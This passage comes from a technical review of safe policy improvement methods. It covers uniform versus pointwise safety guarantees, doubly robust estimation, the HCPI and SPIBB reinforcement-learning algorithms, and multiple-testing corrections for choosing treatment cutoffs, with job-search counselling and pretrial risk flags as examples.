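The construction with rare, enormous losses satisfies all three conditions. A randomised trial with a 50% chance of counselling can have any distribution of potential outcomes, including one in which counselling very occasionally leads to an enormous loss. With several candidate cutoffs, the losses can be attached to every change from the baseline, making all the candidates worse than the baseline at once. Therefore, no algorithm that is asymptotically safe over 𝒫 as defined can have a limiting detection rate above γ under any distribution in 𝒫.

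In Proposition 1, they nevertheless claim uniform convergence over 𝒫 for a test with good detection rates, under three added conditions. The estimated outcome and propensity models must be bounded, the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, and the share of people whose treatment changes must be bounded away from zero. None of these conditions limits the outcomes themselves.

The proof relies on a theorem by Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). That theorem gives uniform convergence, but over a smaller class of distributions. Every distribution in that class must satisfy the theorem's conditions with the same constants ε, c and C and the same error limit δₙ, which shrinks to zero.

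| Condition in the double machine learning theorem | Counterpart in Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|
| True propensities between ε and 1 − ε | Positivity, provided one constant applies to the whole class |
| Estimated propensities between ε and 1 − ε | Bounded estimates, which do not keep a propensity away from 0 |
| Some moment of the outcome above the second is at most C | None |
| Noise variance at most C for people with any given characteristics | None |
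| Noise variance at least c on average | A minimum share of people whose treatment changes, but no minimum noise |
| Error of each model at most δₙ | None |
| Product of the two errors at most δₙ/√n | The same rate, but not explicitly with one limit for all distributions |

"Noise" here is the difference between a person's outcome and the average for people with the same characteristics and treatment. The missing moment condition would exclude rare, enormous losses.

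The minimum share matters even when outcomes are binary. Suppose a candidate changes the treatment of only 10 clients on average, however large the sample is. Counselling lowers these clients' chance of finding a job from 50% to 49.9%, and each of them had a 90% chance of being counselled in the trial data. A counselled client who found a job then adds 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to the inverse-propensity total for the policy difference, and an uncounselled client who found a job subtracts 1/0.1, or 10.

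The sample contains an average of 0.5 people of the second kind, and about 61% of samples contain none. In those samples the estimate is zero or positive, and the candidate passes the safety test if at least three counselled clients found jobs. Overall, this harmful candidate passes about 50% of the time. This happens even though the outcomes are bounded and every propensity is between 10% and 90%, because a sum over a handful of people is not close to normal, even if the file contains a million records. Requiring the candidate to affect at least, say, 5% of the population rules this out, because the number of affected clients then grows with the sample. The affected group's outcomes must also have some noise, since noise among people the change does not affect has no effect on the estimate.

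The conditions on the models are harder to state as properties of a population. Cho and colleagues' estimator combines a model of outcomes with a model of propensities, and its bias depends on the product of their errors. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the estimate is on the order of 1/√n, or 0.01. If each model has a typical error of 0.1, the product is also 0.01, so the bias can be as large as the standard error. Both errors therefore have to be smaller than n to the power −1/4, or one model has to be accurate enough to compensate for the other.

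A method that eventually learns every outcome pattern does not satisfy this requirement uniformly over all distributions, because for any sample size some patterns are too irregular to learn from that many records. The class of distributions the guarantee covers therefore depends on the method the analyst chooses. Linear regression qualifies for populations in which average outcomes are close to linear in the recorded characteristics, while a random forest (an average of many decision trees) qualifies for a different set.

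Randomised trials relax this requirement. If the propensities are known, the product of the errors is zero, and *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* requires only that the outcome model's error shrink to zero. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the propensity is the same for everyone, and they estimate it as the share of people treated. The error of this estimate is of order 1/√n, so the outcome model's error can again shrink slowly.

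The supremum claim is justified, then, for a class with these properties:

- Nobody's treatment affects anyone else's outcome, and there is no unmeasured confounding.
- True and estimated propensities stay between ε and 1 − ε.
- Some moment of the outcome above the second, and the noise variance for people with any given characteristics, are at most C.
- Each candidate changes the treatment of at least a fixed share of people, whose outcomes have at least a fixed amount of noise.
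- The chosen modelling methods satisfy common limits on their separate errors and on the product of those errors.

The French job-search application meets several of these conditions because reemployment is a binary outcome and the data come from a randomised experiment. Cutoffs very close to the baseline would have to be excluded as candidates. The simulated data also meet the moment conditions, but they violate one of Proposition 1's conditions because the outcome model is linear in normally distributed characteristics, so its estimates are unbounded. This doesn't matter, since the double machine learning theorem limits only a moment of the model's error.

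### When the old policy left nothing to chance

All of these classes assume positivity. Many public policies violate it by design, because officials apply a fixed rule to everyone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied one such rule, the Public Safety Assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment gives judges scores and recommendations on whether to release people awaiting trial.

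The assessment includes a flag for an elevated risk of new violent crime. An arrestee receives points for factors such as a current violent offence, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and the system raises the flag at four points or more. Because the points fully determine the flag, either flagging or not flagging has probability zero at every score, and inverse-propensity weighting would have to divide by zero.

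The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. The data can be used to estimate the effect of seeing the assessment at each number of points, but not what would have happened if an arrestee with five points had come before the judge without a flag.

Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this gap with partial identification, which finds the range of values consistent with the data and stated assumptions. The data determine a new policy's effect wherever it agrees with the old one. For the remaining cases, the analyst assumes that an action's effect changes by at most a constant λ from one point total to the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues set λ at 0.047 for unflagged arrestees, so the unobserved effect at five points can differ by at most 0.094 from the effect at three points, where arrestees were not flagged. Sampling error widens the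 range further.

Each candidate policy thus has a range of possible values. The method selects the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. With unlimited data, the old policy has no such range, because the records show its value directly. The comparison then guarantees safety in three steps:

V(selected) ≥ lowest possible value of selected ≥ lowest possible value of old = V(old)

The first step holds only if the assumption about λ is true. The second holds because the old policy is among the candidates. Caution limits the improvement even with unlimited data. In a constructed example where one action was better for everyone, this method improved on the old policy by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best policy.

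With a finite sample, the method widens the ranges so that they cover the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. The resulting guarantee is weaker than Definition 3. With probability at least 1 − γ − δ, the selected policy's value is no lower than

V(old) − 8C·R − 14C·√(log(1/δ)/n)

Here δ is a further error probability that the analyst chooses, C is the largest absolute value of the utility, and R measures how easily the set of candidate policies can fit random noise. For simple sets of policies, the whole allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

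This bound limits how much the new policy can lose at every sample size, but not how often it is slightly worse. The allowance shrinks no faster than a standard error, so a candidate half a standard error below the old policy is always within it. The constants are also large. With 1,891 cases, utilities between −1 and 1 and δ = 5%, the last term alone is 0.56, more than a quarter of the utility range.

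For the violence flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues accepted an error probability of 20% for the ranges. They counted both a flag and a new violent crime as losses, and varied the weight of a crime relative to a flag. When a crime weighed between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the existing threshold. For the overall recommendation between cash bail and release on a signature, the data were too noisy to support any change.

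The new threshold depends a good deal on the assumed cost of a flag. The effects of flagging were so uncertain that the method could not show the flags to be useless, only that their possible benefit did not justify their cost when a crime had a low enough weight. The values of λ are also open to dispute. The researchers set them by tripling the largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals, and no amount of data from the old rule could confirm that these values hold for flags the system never issued. The conclusion changed little when they varied the multiple, but that does not test whether effects are smooth at all.

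### A guarantee about individuals

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, prove a finite-sample guarantee for randomised experiments that needs no moment conditions and no accurate model. The outcome is binary, and the guarantee concerns a new person, numbered n + 1:

Pr[ Y(π̂(X)) < Y(0) for person n + 1 ] ≤ γ

The harm rate is the probability that the learned policy treats a new person and the treatment makes their outcome worse than it would have been without it. This probability is over both the data and the choice of the new person.

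The simplest version of the method uses a model that predicts each client's chance of finding a job if they receive counselling. The analyst trains the model on separate data, then takes 999 other clients who received counselling in the trial. Suppose a new client has a predicted chance of 70%. Among the 999, the analyst counts those who had a predicted chance of at least 70% but found no job. If there are 40 such clients, the new client's p-value is (1 + 40)/(1 + 999) = 4.1%. The policy treats everyone whose p-value is at most γ, so with γ = 5% this client receives counselling.

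The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the new client would find no job even with counselling. The policy treats such a client only if their prediction is one of the 50 highest among those of the 1,000 people who fail with counselling. Ties aside, at most 50 people can be in that group. The new client comes from the same population as the others, so their chance of being in that group is at most 5%. Harm requires failure with counselling, so the harm rate is also at most 5%. A poor model would make the policy treat the wrong people, but the guarantee would still hold.

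Counting everyone who fails with counselling as harmed overstates the harm, since some would have failed anyway. To reduce this overstatement, Jin and Egami also use untreated people, and choose for each kind of person whichever group gives the tighter limit on harm. Some caution is unavoidable because no one can be observed both with and without treatment. If a treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the share of people it harms could be anything from 0 to 40%. The data cannot narrow this range without further assumptions, so the method allows for the worst case.

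The result is consistent with Bahadur and Savage's theorem, which concerns means of outcomes with no common bound. A loss with probability 1/(10n) can shift a mean by any amount if it is large enough, but it raises the probability of harm by at most 1/(10n). The outcomes here are also binary, and Hoeffding's inequality already gave a finite-sample guarantee about the policy value for such outcomes.

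Limiting a policy's harm rate does not make it safe in the sense of Definition 3, and a policy that is safe in that sense can still have a high harm rate. Jin and Egami give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It raises the average, so it has a higher policy value than no treatment, but its harm rate is 40%. They also note that treating people at random with probability γ satisfies their guarantee. If γ is 5% and the treatment harms everybody, that policy has a harm rate of 5% but is certain to have a lower value than treating nobody.

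In simulations with a 10% limit on the harm rate, 500 to 2,000 records and 200 runs per setting, the method kept the rate close to 10%. Three alternatives far exceeded the limit. The simulated potential outcomes had the least favourable relationship that the observable data allowed, which violates an assumption of one of the alternatives. Another was designed to maximise average outcomes, with no limit on harm.

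The finite-sample guarantee requires known propensities. In its general form, the method weights each record by the inverse of its probability of inclusion in the comparison group. If people like a new person rarely appear in that group, the new person has a large weight, which pushes their p-value towards 1, so the policy usually leaves them untreated. The guarantee does not require a common lower limit on the propensities.

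With observational data, the analyst has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds in finite samples. Jin and Egami prove that the limiting harm rate is at most γ if either the weights or the outcome models are consistent, under further conditions that include overlap between treated and untreated people. Their theorem bounds the limit for each fixed distribution without taking a supremum over distributions, so the guarantee is pointwise.

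## Safe and semi-safe: High Confidence Policy Improvement

A job-search service makes one decision about each client and later sees one outcome. In reinforcement learning, a policy usually makes a series of decisions, each of which can affect the situations that follow. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues presented an algorithm to limit the probability of a bad change in this setting, called High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI). It returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays.

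An earlier method, conservative policy iteration, guarantees with high probability that it will improve the current policy if that policy is far enough from the best one. But on a small test problem, Thomas and colleagues found that it needed more data to make a single change than their plots covered. HCPI does not guarantee that it will change the policy, so Thomas (2015) dropped the name HCPI, which wrongly implied guaranteed improvement, in the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

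### Trajectories and importance weights

A trajectory records the state, action and reward at each step of one run of a policy. In online advertising, one of the test problems, a trajectory is one user's visits to a website. The state describes the user, the action is the kind of advertisement shown, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sometimes later rewards count for less in the sum. The policy value V(π) is the average return when π makes every decision.

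To value a candidate using trajectories from the old policy, HCPI multiplies each return by an importance weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, and T is the number of steps. When T = 1 and the candidate policy is deterministic, this is inverse-propensity weighting.

The weights vary more as the number of steps grows. Suppose the old policy chooses between advertisements A and B by a coin flip, and the candidate would show A 90% of the time. Each visit multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the user saw A and by 0.2 if the user saw B. After ten visits the average weight is still 1, but a user who saw A every time has a weight of 357, and a user who saw each advertisement five times has a weight of 0.006. The 5.5% of users who saw A at least eight times account for 93% of the total weight on average.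 The variance of the weights is about 140 after ten visits and 19,800 after twenty.

### Searching for a candidate that can pass

HCPI searches for a candidate on one-fifth of the trajectories and tests it on the rest. The policy with the highest estimated value may have too low a confidence bound to pass the test, so for each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the search data to predict the lower confidence bound on the test data. If the predicted bound reaches the required level v₀, the policy's score is its estimated value. Otherwise its score is the predicted bound.

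Suppose v₀ is 0.50. A policy with an estimated value of 0.70 and a predicted bound of 0.45 scores 0.45. It ranks below a policy with an estimated value of 0.60 and a predicted bound of 0.52, which scores 0.60.

With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the search data but fail the test. One variant of HCPI therefore mixes each candidate with the old policy. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the mixture is half old and half new, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the search data.

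Only the highest-scoring policy goes on to the test. HCPI returns it if its lower bound on the test data is at least v₀.

### Three lower bounds

HCPI can compute the bound in three ways. Each starts from the weighted returns X (one per test trajectory), whose average estimates the candidate's value.

One is a concentration inequality, which is valid at every sample size. Hoeffding's inequality is of this type, but its width grows with the largest possible weight. In Thomas's gridworld experiments it never gave a bound above zero, which is no use when returns cannot be negative. HCPI avoids the problem by reducing every X above a threshold c to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the original:

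L = X̄_c − s_c · √(2 ln(2/γ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/γ) / (3(n − 1))

X̄_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of the reduced values. For γ = 5%, the multiplier on the standard error is 2.72 instead of 1.645, and the last term is about 8.6c/n. The algorithm uses one-twentieth of the test data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of c. In the advertising example, suppose every return is 1, so the candidate's value is also 1. With 10,000 trajectories and no reduction, the bound is typically about 0.37. Setting c to 40 lowers the average to 0.69 but raises the bound to about 0.54. With 1,000 trajectories and the same c, the bound is about zero.

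Another option is the one-sided t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed.

The third is a bias-corrected bootstrap. It draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the observed values and averages each one. A simple bootstrap bound for γ = 5% is the 100th lowest of these averages. The corrected version moves that position up or down to allow for bias and skewness.

### What "semi-safe" means

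Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy with a value below v₀ with probability at most γ. The only assumption they allow is that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, which requires that the way states and rewards arise does not change over time. This definition is finite-sample safety relative to v₀, and HCPI meets it when using the concentration inequality.

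High Confidence Policy Improvement calls HCPI semi-safe when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, meaning that its safety depends on an assumption that is false but reasonable, such as that the average is normally distributed. The paper argues that assuming an unchanging environment may be less realistic than assuming normality. Website users do change their habits, and with thousands of trajectories the average may be close to normal. This is a good reason not to insist on exact bounds in a changing environment, but it does not quantify the error rate of the approximate bounds.

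Semi-safety differs from asymptotic safety because it does not specify a limit. Thomas describes the t-test and bootstrap as intended to give an error rate of about γ, rather than at most γ. The usual justification for the t-test is the central limit theorem, which gives only a pointwise guarantee for a fixed candidate and environment.

A uniform guarantee is possible under further conditions. If trajectories have at most T steps and the old policy takes every action with probability at least ε, no weight can exceed (1/ε)ᵀ. This bound and a positive lower bound on the variance together satisfy the moment conditions for the t-test. But with ε = 0.1 and ten steps, weights could be as large as ten billion, so guaranteeing an error rate near γ could require far more data than any real dataset contains.

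### How often the bounds fail

Thomas and colleagues compared the three bounds on data from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They ran 100,000 trials at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 and counted how often each 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. The concentration bound never did. The t-test's error rate started well below the 5% target and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the experiment with a million trials and samples as small as five, the bootstrap's error rate was somewhat above 5%.

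The t-test is conservative here because the long tail is on the right. A sample that misses the rare large values has a low average and so a low bound, while one that includes several has a high average but also a large standard error, which lowers the bound. Rare, enormous losses would have the opposite effect, because samples that missed them would make the policy look too good. HCPI rules out such losses by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a weighted return is never negative. The t-test's error rate can still exceed γ, for example when the weights are all near 1 and nearly every return is 1, with a few rare failures.

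The gamma distribution, which stands in for real importance weights, has a skewness of only 1.4, compared with 27 for the weights in the ten-visit advertising example. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction of each bound's error than of its size.

Thomas also tested the bounds on importance-weighted returns from simulated problems. The exact bounds made almost no errors. The t-test and the ordinary bootstrap had error rates of around 5%, sometimes higher. Each setting had 100 trials, so a 5% rate is uncertain by about two percentage points.

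The semi-safe version that Thomas recommends combines the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This makes the estimate less variable but biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and leaves the plain return, which estimates the old policy's value. When the candidate was worse than the old policy and there were few trajectories, the error rate was far too high. Thomas considers this tolerable because the bound seldom exceeded the old policy's value, so it would seldom justify a switch. This reasoning holds only if v₀ is at least as high as the old policy's value.

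### Results on three problems

Three test problems show how much data HCPI needs to find an improvement:

| Problem | Task | Results of the batch algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Cross a 4 × 4 grid in as few steps as possible | With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with mixing changed the policy. With 700, every version tested improved it. |
| Mountain car | Rock an underpowered car out of a valley | With 50 trajectories, the concentration bound never allowed a change. It allowed improvements with 900, or 400 with mixing. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. |
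| Digital marketing | Choose between two classes of advertisement over up to ten visits | Semi-safe versions improved the policy with as few as 1,000 trajectories, according to Thomas's text, although the plotted results begin at 10,000. |

The gridworld and marketing results are from Thomas, and the mountain-car results are from Thomas and colleagues. In mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached an average return of about 0.6 out of 1 with 200 trajectories, while the concentration bound needed more than that to make any reliable change. The marketing problem used a simulator built from a large company's website data. A policy that showed the two classes of advertisement equally often got clicks on about 0.27% of visits, so most trajectories had a return of zero.

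Thomas and colleagues tested an incremental version, which repeats the procedure as new data arrive. They found no errors in the gridworld or marketing problems and an error rate below 0.6% in mountain car, against a target of 5%. But the starting policies left a lot of room for improvement, so the search was unlikely to propose a worse one. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how the method handles policies slightly worse than the baseline, where errors are most likely.

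### A fixed number in place of the baseline

HCPI compares a lower bound on the candidate policy's value with a user-supplied number v₀. This is appropriate if v₀ is a target, such as a click rate promised in a contract. But in the 2015 experiments, v₀ was an estimate of the starting policy's value, and the algorithm treated it as exact. If the estimate is too low, a candidate's value can exceed v₀ and still be below the baseline's.

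Suppose the candidate's value is just below the baseline's, and the two estimates are normal and come from separate data. The test requires the candidate's estimate to exceed the baseline's by 1.645 times the candidate's standard error. But the difference between the estimates also varies because of the error in the baseline's value:

| Baseline's standard error, relative to the candidate's | Actual error rate when γ = 5% |
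|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| half | 7% |
| equal | 12% |
| double | 23% |

More data does not correct the error from treating the baseline's estimated value as a fixed number if the standard errors of the baseline and candidate estimates shrink at the same rate. The procedure would then not be asymptotically safe relative to the baseline, even though every lower bound on the candidate's value was valid. Treating the baseline's value as fixed does little harm if years of records have made it almost certain.

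The remedy is to compute the lower bound for the policy difference τ. With separate samples of equal precision, the standard error of the difference is 41% larger than that of the candidate's value alone, so the candidate needs a larger estimated gain to pass. Estimating both values from the same trajectories is often better. If the old policy generated them, each trajectory contributes its return times (w − 1), where w is its importance weight. When the two policies behave alike, w is close to 1 and the contribution is close to zero, so much of the shared noise cancels.

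### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Importance weighting becomes impractical over long sequences because the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a different approach, SPIBB, which builds a model of the environment from the data and counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a minimum N, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum. If the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is rare in the data, the new policy keeps 0.2 for the third and gives 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

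Laroche and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound with a slack term. With probability at least 1 − γ, the new policy's value is no lower than V(π₀) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − β)) · √((2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / γ)) − (estimated gain)

V_max is a limit on the size of the return, β is the discount on later rewards, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The slack ζ shrinks as N grows, but while ζ is positive, the bound limits only the size of a loss, as does the bound of Ben-Michael and colleagues.

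The algorithm needs the baseline's action probabilities as input. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when the analyst estimates these probabilities from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff at N with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that the safety proof for this softer version fails because it assumes that uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than uncertainty about the current one. Their counterexample is a state that leads to n others with equal probability. Each of these receives about 1/n of the visits, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. With a discount factor above 0.71, two successor states are enough to break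 the assumption.

They count three algorithms as provably safe: the original SPIBB, their own corrected soft version, and DUIPI, an older method whose guarantee depends on an approximate variance and a normality assumption. In practice, though, the best performer in the SPIBB family was a soft variant with no guarantee.

The proofs also require a great deal of data. In a simulated boating problem with 25 states and five actions, Scholl and colleagues asked for a guarantee that the new policy would score at most 8 points below a baseline of about 30. SPIBB would have needed N = 1,832,114 visits to a state–action pair before departing from the baseline there. When they tuned the algorithm for performance alone, they set N to 7.

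### Abstaining before the test

The abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues also keeps the baseline in uncertain cases, but it does so for individual decisions and uses a safety test on the policy difference. An abstaining policy can treat a person, not treat them, or abstain. During the search, the reward for abstaining is the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus p.

The algorithm uses half of the search data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all other policies with estimated values close to that. It modifies each of these other policies to abstain wherever the policy disagrees with the leading one. It then uses the other half of the search data to pick the modified policy with the highest value, including the bonus. In the job-search example, if cutoffs of 45 and 50 looked about equally good, a policy built from the two would abstain for clients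 aged 45 to 49.

To make this a safe policy improvement method, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's action. Clients aged 45 to 49 would then go without counselling, as before. These clients no longer contribute to the estimated difference, which reduces its noise. A larger bonus leads to more abstention, so the method repeats the search with several bonuses. It then tests the resulting candidates in order on separate data and returns the first one that passes. With five bonuses and γ = 5%, each test allows a 1% error rate, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.33. This keeps the overall error rate within 5%, as far as the normal approximation holds.

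Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of HCPI, one using a finite-sample bound and the other a t-test, and with the simpler method of testing only the empirical welfare maximiser. In the simulated population, treatment helped some people and harmed others, depending on two of five characteristics. They varied the noise and the room for improvement over the baseline, using 200 to 5,000 records.

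With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did best. From 1,000 records, the abstention method improved on the baseline more often than either version of HCPI and had the largest average gain among accepted policies. Its error rate stayed at or below 5%. But each simulated person received only one treatment, so the comparison did not involve the long products of weights that HCPI was designed to handle. The simulated outcomes also had normally distributed noise and therefore no lower limit, which HCPI's concentration bound requires.

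## Moving a treatment cutoff: CSPI and CSPI-MT

Cho and colleagues wrote Definition 3 for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. The score S is any number calculated from a person's pre-treatment characteristics. The job-search service uses age, a hospital could use disease severity, and an advertiser could use the predicted effect of an advertisement. CSPI (Calibrated Safe Policy Improvement) tests one new cutoff against the current one, and CSPI-MT (for "multiple testing") tests several at once.

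### People between the cutoffs

If a service lowers its cutoff from 55 to 45, only clients aged 45 to 54 can contribute to the policy difference. For a new cutoff c below the current cutoff c₀,

τ(c) = E[ 1{c ≤ S < c₀} · (Y(1) − Y(0)) ]

If the service raises the cutoff instead, the people between the two cutoffs lose the treatment, and the sign reverses. A baseline that treats nobody has c₀ = ∞, and one that treats everybody has c₀ = −∞.

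Testing a new cutoff therefore tests the treatment's average effect on the people between the old and new cutoffs. If a service counsels everybody and a cutoff of 30 passes the safety test, that is evidence that counselling harms clients under 30 on average. Cho and colleagues suggest also using the test to check scores that predict each person's benefit. The natural baseline is to treat everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. If some other cutoff passes, the predictions are probably miscalibrated.

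### The doubly robust estimate

For a client between the cutoffs, the inverse-propensity estimate of the effect is Y/e if the client received counselling and −Y/(1 − e) if not, where e is the propensity of counselling. CSPI replaces this with a doubly robust term:

ψ = μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ + A(Y − μ̂₁)/ê − (1 − A)(Y − μ̂₀)/(1 − ê)

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are a model's predictions of the client's outcome with and without counselling, and ê is the estimated propensity. The term starts with the predicted effect, then corrects it using the gap between the actual outcome and the prediction. The term is zero for clients outside the two cutoffs.

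Suppose ê is 0.5 and the model correctly predicts a 35% chance of a job with counselling and 30% without.

| Client | Inverse-propensity term | Doubly robust term |
|---|---|---|
| Counselled, found a job | 2 | 1.35 |
| Counselled, no job | 0 | −0.65 |
| Not counselled, found a job | −2 | −1.35 |
| Not counselled, no job | 0 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1.14 | 0.94 |

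Both averages equal the true effect, but inverse-propensity weighting would need 48% more records to have the same standard error.

The name "doubly robust" refers to what happens when the models are wrong. Among clients with the same characteristics, the part of ψ that estimates the outcome with counselling averages μ̂₁ + (e/ê)(μ₁ − μ̂₁), where μ₁ is the true average. Its bias is

(μ̂₁ − μ₁)(ê − e) / ê

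The bias is zero if either model is right. If the predicted chance of a job is 45% instead of 35%, and the estimated propensity is 0.55 instead of 0.50, the bias is about 0.009. With the same error in the propensity, the inverse-propensity estimate of this average would be off by 0.032.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) advise in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* against combining inverse-propensity weighting with generic machine-learning models, because such weighting lacks this protection.

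### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can memorise its training records. If it predicts exactly 1 for a counselled client who found a job, the correction Y − μ̂₁ is zero, even if the model's predictions for similar clients are far off. The estimate then depends on the model alone, and the standard error is too small.

Cross-fitting avoids this problem:

1. Divide the records at random into K equal parts.
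2. For each part, train the outcome and propensity models on the other K − 1 parts.
3. Calculate ψ for each client using the models that did not train on that client's record.
4. Average the terms to obtain τ̂, and divide their standard deviation by √n to obtain the standard error.

Every record helps train the models and estimate τ, but each model makes predictions only for clients outside its training data.

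The result depends somewhat on how the data are randomly divided. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, suggest repeating the procedure many times, reporting the mean or median estimate, and adding the spread between repetitions to the standard error. CSPI divides the data once. If an analyst kept redividing the data until a cutoff passed, the error rate could rise above γ, because each new division gives another chance to pass by luck.

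### Why the variance is the smallest possible

Let D equal 1 for people between the cutoffs and 0 for everyone else. With accurate models, the variance of ψ is

Var[ D(μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)) ] + E[ D( σ₁²(X)/e(X) + σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X)) ) ]

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of outcomes, with and without treatment, among people with the same characteristics. The Var term is there because treatment effects differ between people and a sample contains a random mix of them. The E term comes from differences in outcomes that the characteristics cannot predict.

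Inverse-propensity weighting also has noise from predictable differences between clients. If the counselled clients in a sample happen to be unusually employable, counselling looks better than it is. The doubly robust term subtracts the predicted outcomes, which removes this noise.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the remaining variance equals the semiparametric efficiency bound. This bound is the smallest large-sample variance that a "regular and asymptotically linear" estimator can have unless the analyst assumes more about the population. In large samples, such an estimator behaves like an average with one term per record, and slight changes in the population do not abruptly change the distribution of its errors. Because the variance reaches the bound, Cho and colleagues describe their test as the least conservative of those based on a normal approximation.

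Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard machine-learning methods with default settings may learn too slowly to meet this minimum, in which case the theory does not apply. This can make the confidence bound invalid with observational data, but only makes it wider in a large randomised trial with known propensities.

The safety test for a single cutoff is the one-sided test from the job-search example, with the doubly robust estimate and its standard error.

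### One multiplier for several cutoffs

Like HCPI, CSPI and CSPI-MT use one-fifth of the data for the search and the rest for the test. A cutoff chosen from so few records is unreliable, so CSPI-MT can test several cutoffs and adopt one if any passes. Keeping the overall error rate at γ requires a larger multiplier on the standard errors than a single test would.

The Bonferroni correction gives each of k cutoffs an error rate of γ/k. It is valid for any set of estimates but does not account for the overlap between cutoffs. Suppose the baseline treats nobody, a cutoff of 45 would treat 40% of clients, and a cutoff of 50 would treat 32%. If each treated client adds the same amount of noise, the two estimates have a correlation of √(0.32/0.40) ≈ 0.89. Their errors usually occur in the same samples, so the chance of at least one error is well below the sum of the two error rates. A multiplier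 of 1.80 is enough here, compared with 1.96 under Bonferroni.

CSPI-MT finds this smaller multiplier by simulation, using a method called the sup-t band:

1. Estimate the variances of the cutoffs' estimates and the covariances between them.
2. Draw 10,000 normal vectors with mean zero and those variances and covariances. Each vector imitates the estimation errors in one sample.
3. Divide each entry by its standard deviation and record the largest entry in each vector.
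4. Set the multiplier q to the number that a share γ of these maxima exceed.
5. For each cutoff, calculate the lower bound L = τ̂ − q · SE.

The saving grows with the number of cutoffs. The multipliers below are for γ = 5%, a baseline that treats nobody, and cutoffs that would treat equally spaced shares of the population, so ten cutoffs would treat 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They again assume that each affected person adds the same noise.

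| Cutoffs tested | Bonferroni multiplier | Sup-t multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 2.39 |

With ten cutoffs, Bonferroni needs about 29% more records to give equally tight bounds. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) reports two-sided sup-t bands that were 15% and 35% narrower than Bonferroni bands in two economic applications.

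Cho and colleagues describe this test in Algorithm 2 of their paper, which has a sign error. The algorithm takes the smallest standardised entry of each vector and then the lower γ quantile of those minima, which is negative (about −1.9 for two cutoffs). It then multiplies this quantile by the standard error and subtracts the product from the estimate, which puts the "lower" bound above the estimate. A cutoff slightly worse than the baseline would then pass about 97% of the time. The formula should add the product instead. It should also use the square roots of the variances, where the text has their inverses. The error rates in the paper's simulations would not have been possible with the wrong sign, so the code was presumably correct.

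### Why any passing cutoff will do

If several cutoffs pass, CSPI-MT re-estimates their gains using all the data, including the records from the search and the test, and returns the cutoff with the highest estimate. The bounds hold for all the tested cutoffs at once, so reusing the data does not affect safety, although it would normally reintroduce the winner's curse.

Take the cutoffs chosen in the search as fixed, and let G be the event that every tested cutoff's lower bound is at or below its true policy difference:

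Lᵢ ≤ τᵢ for all i

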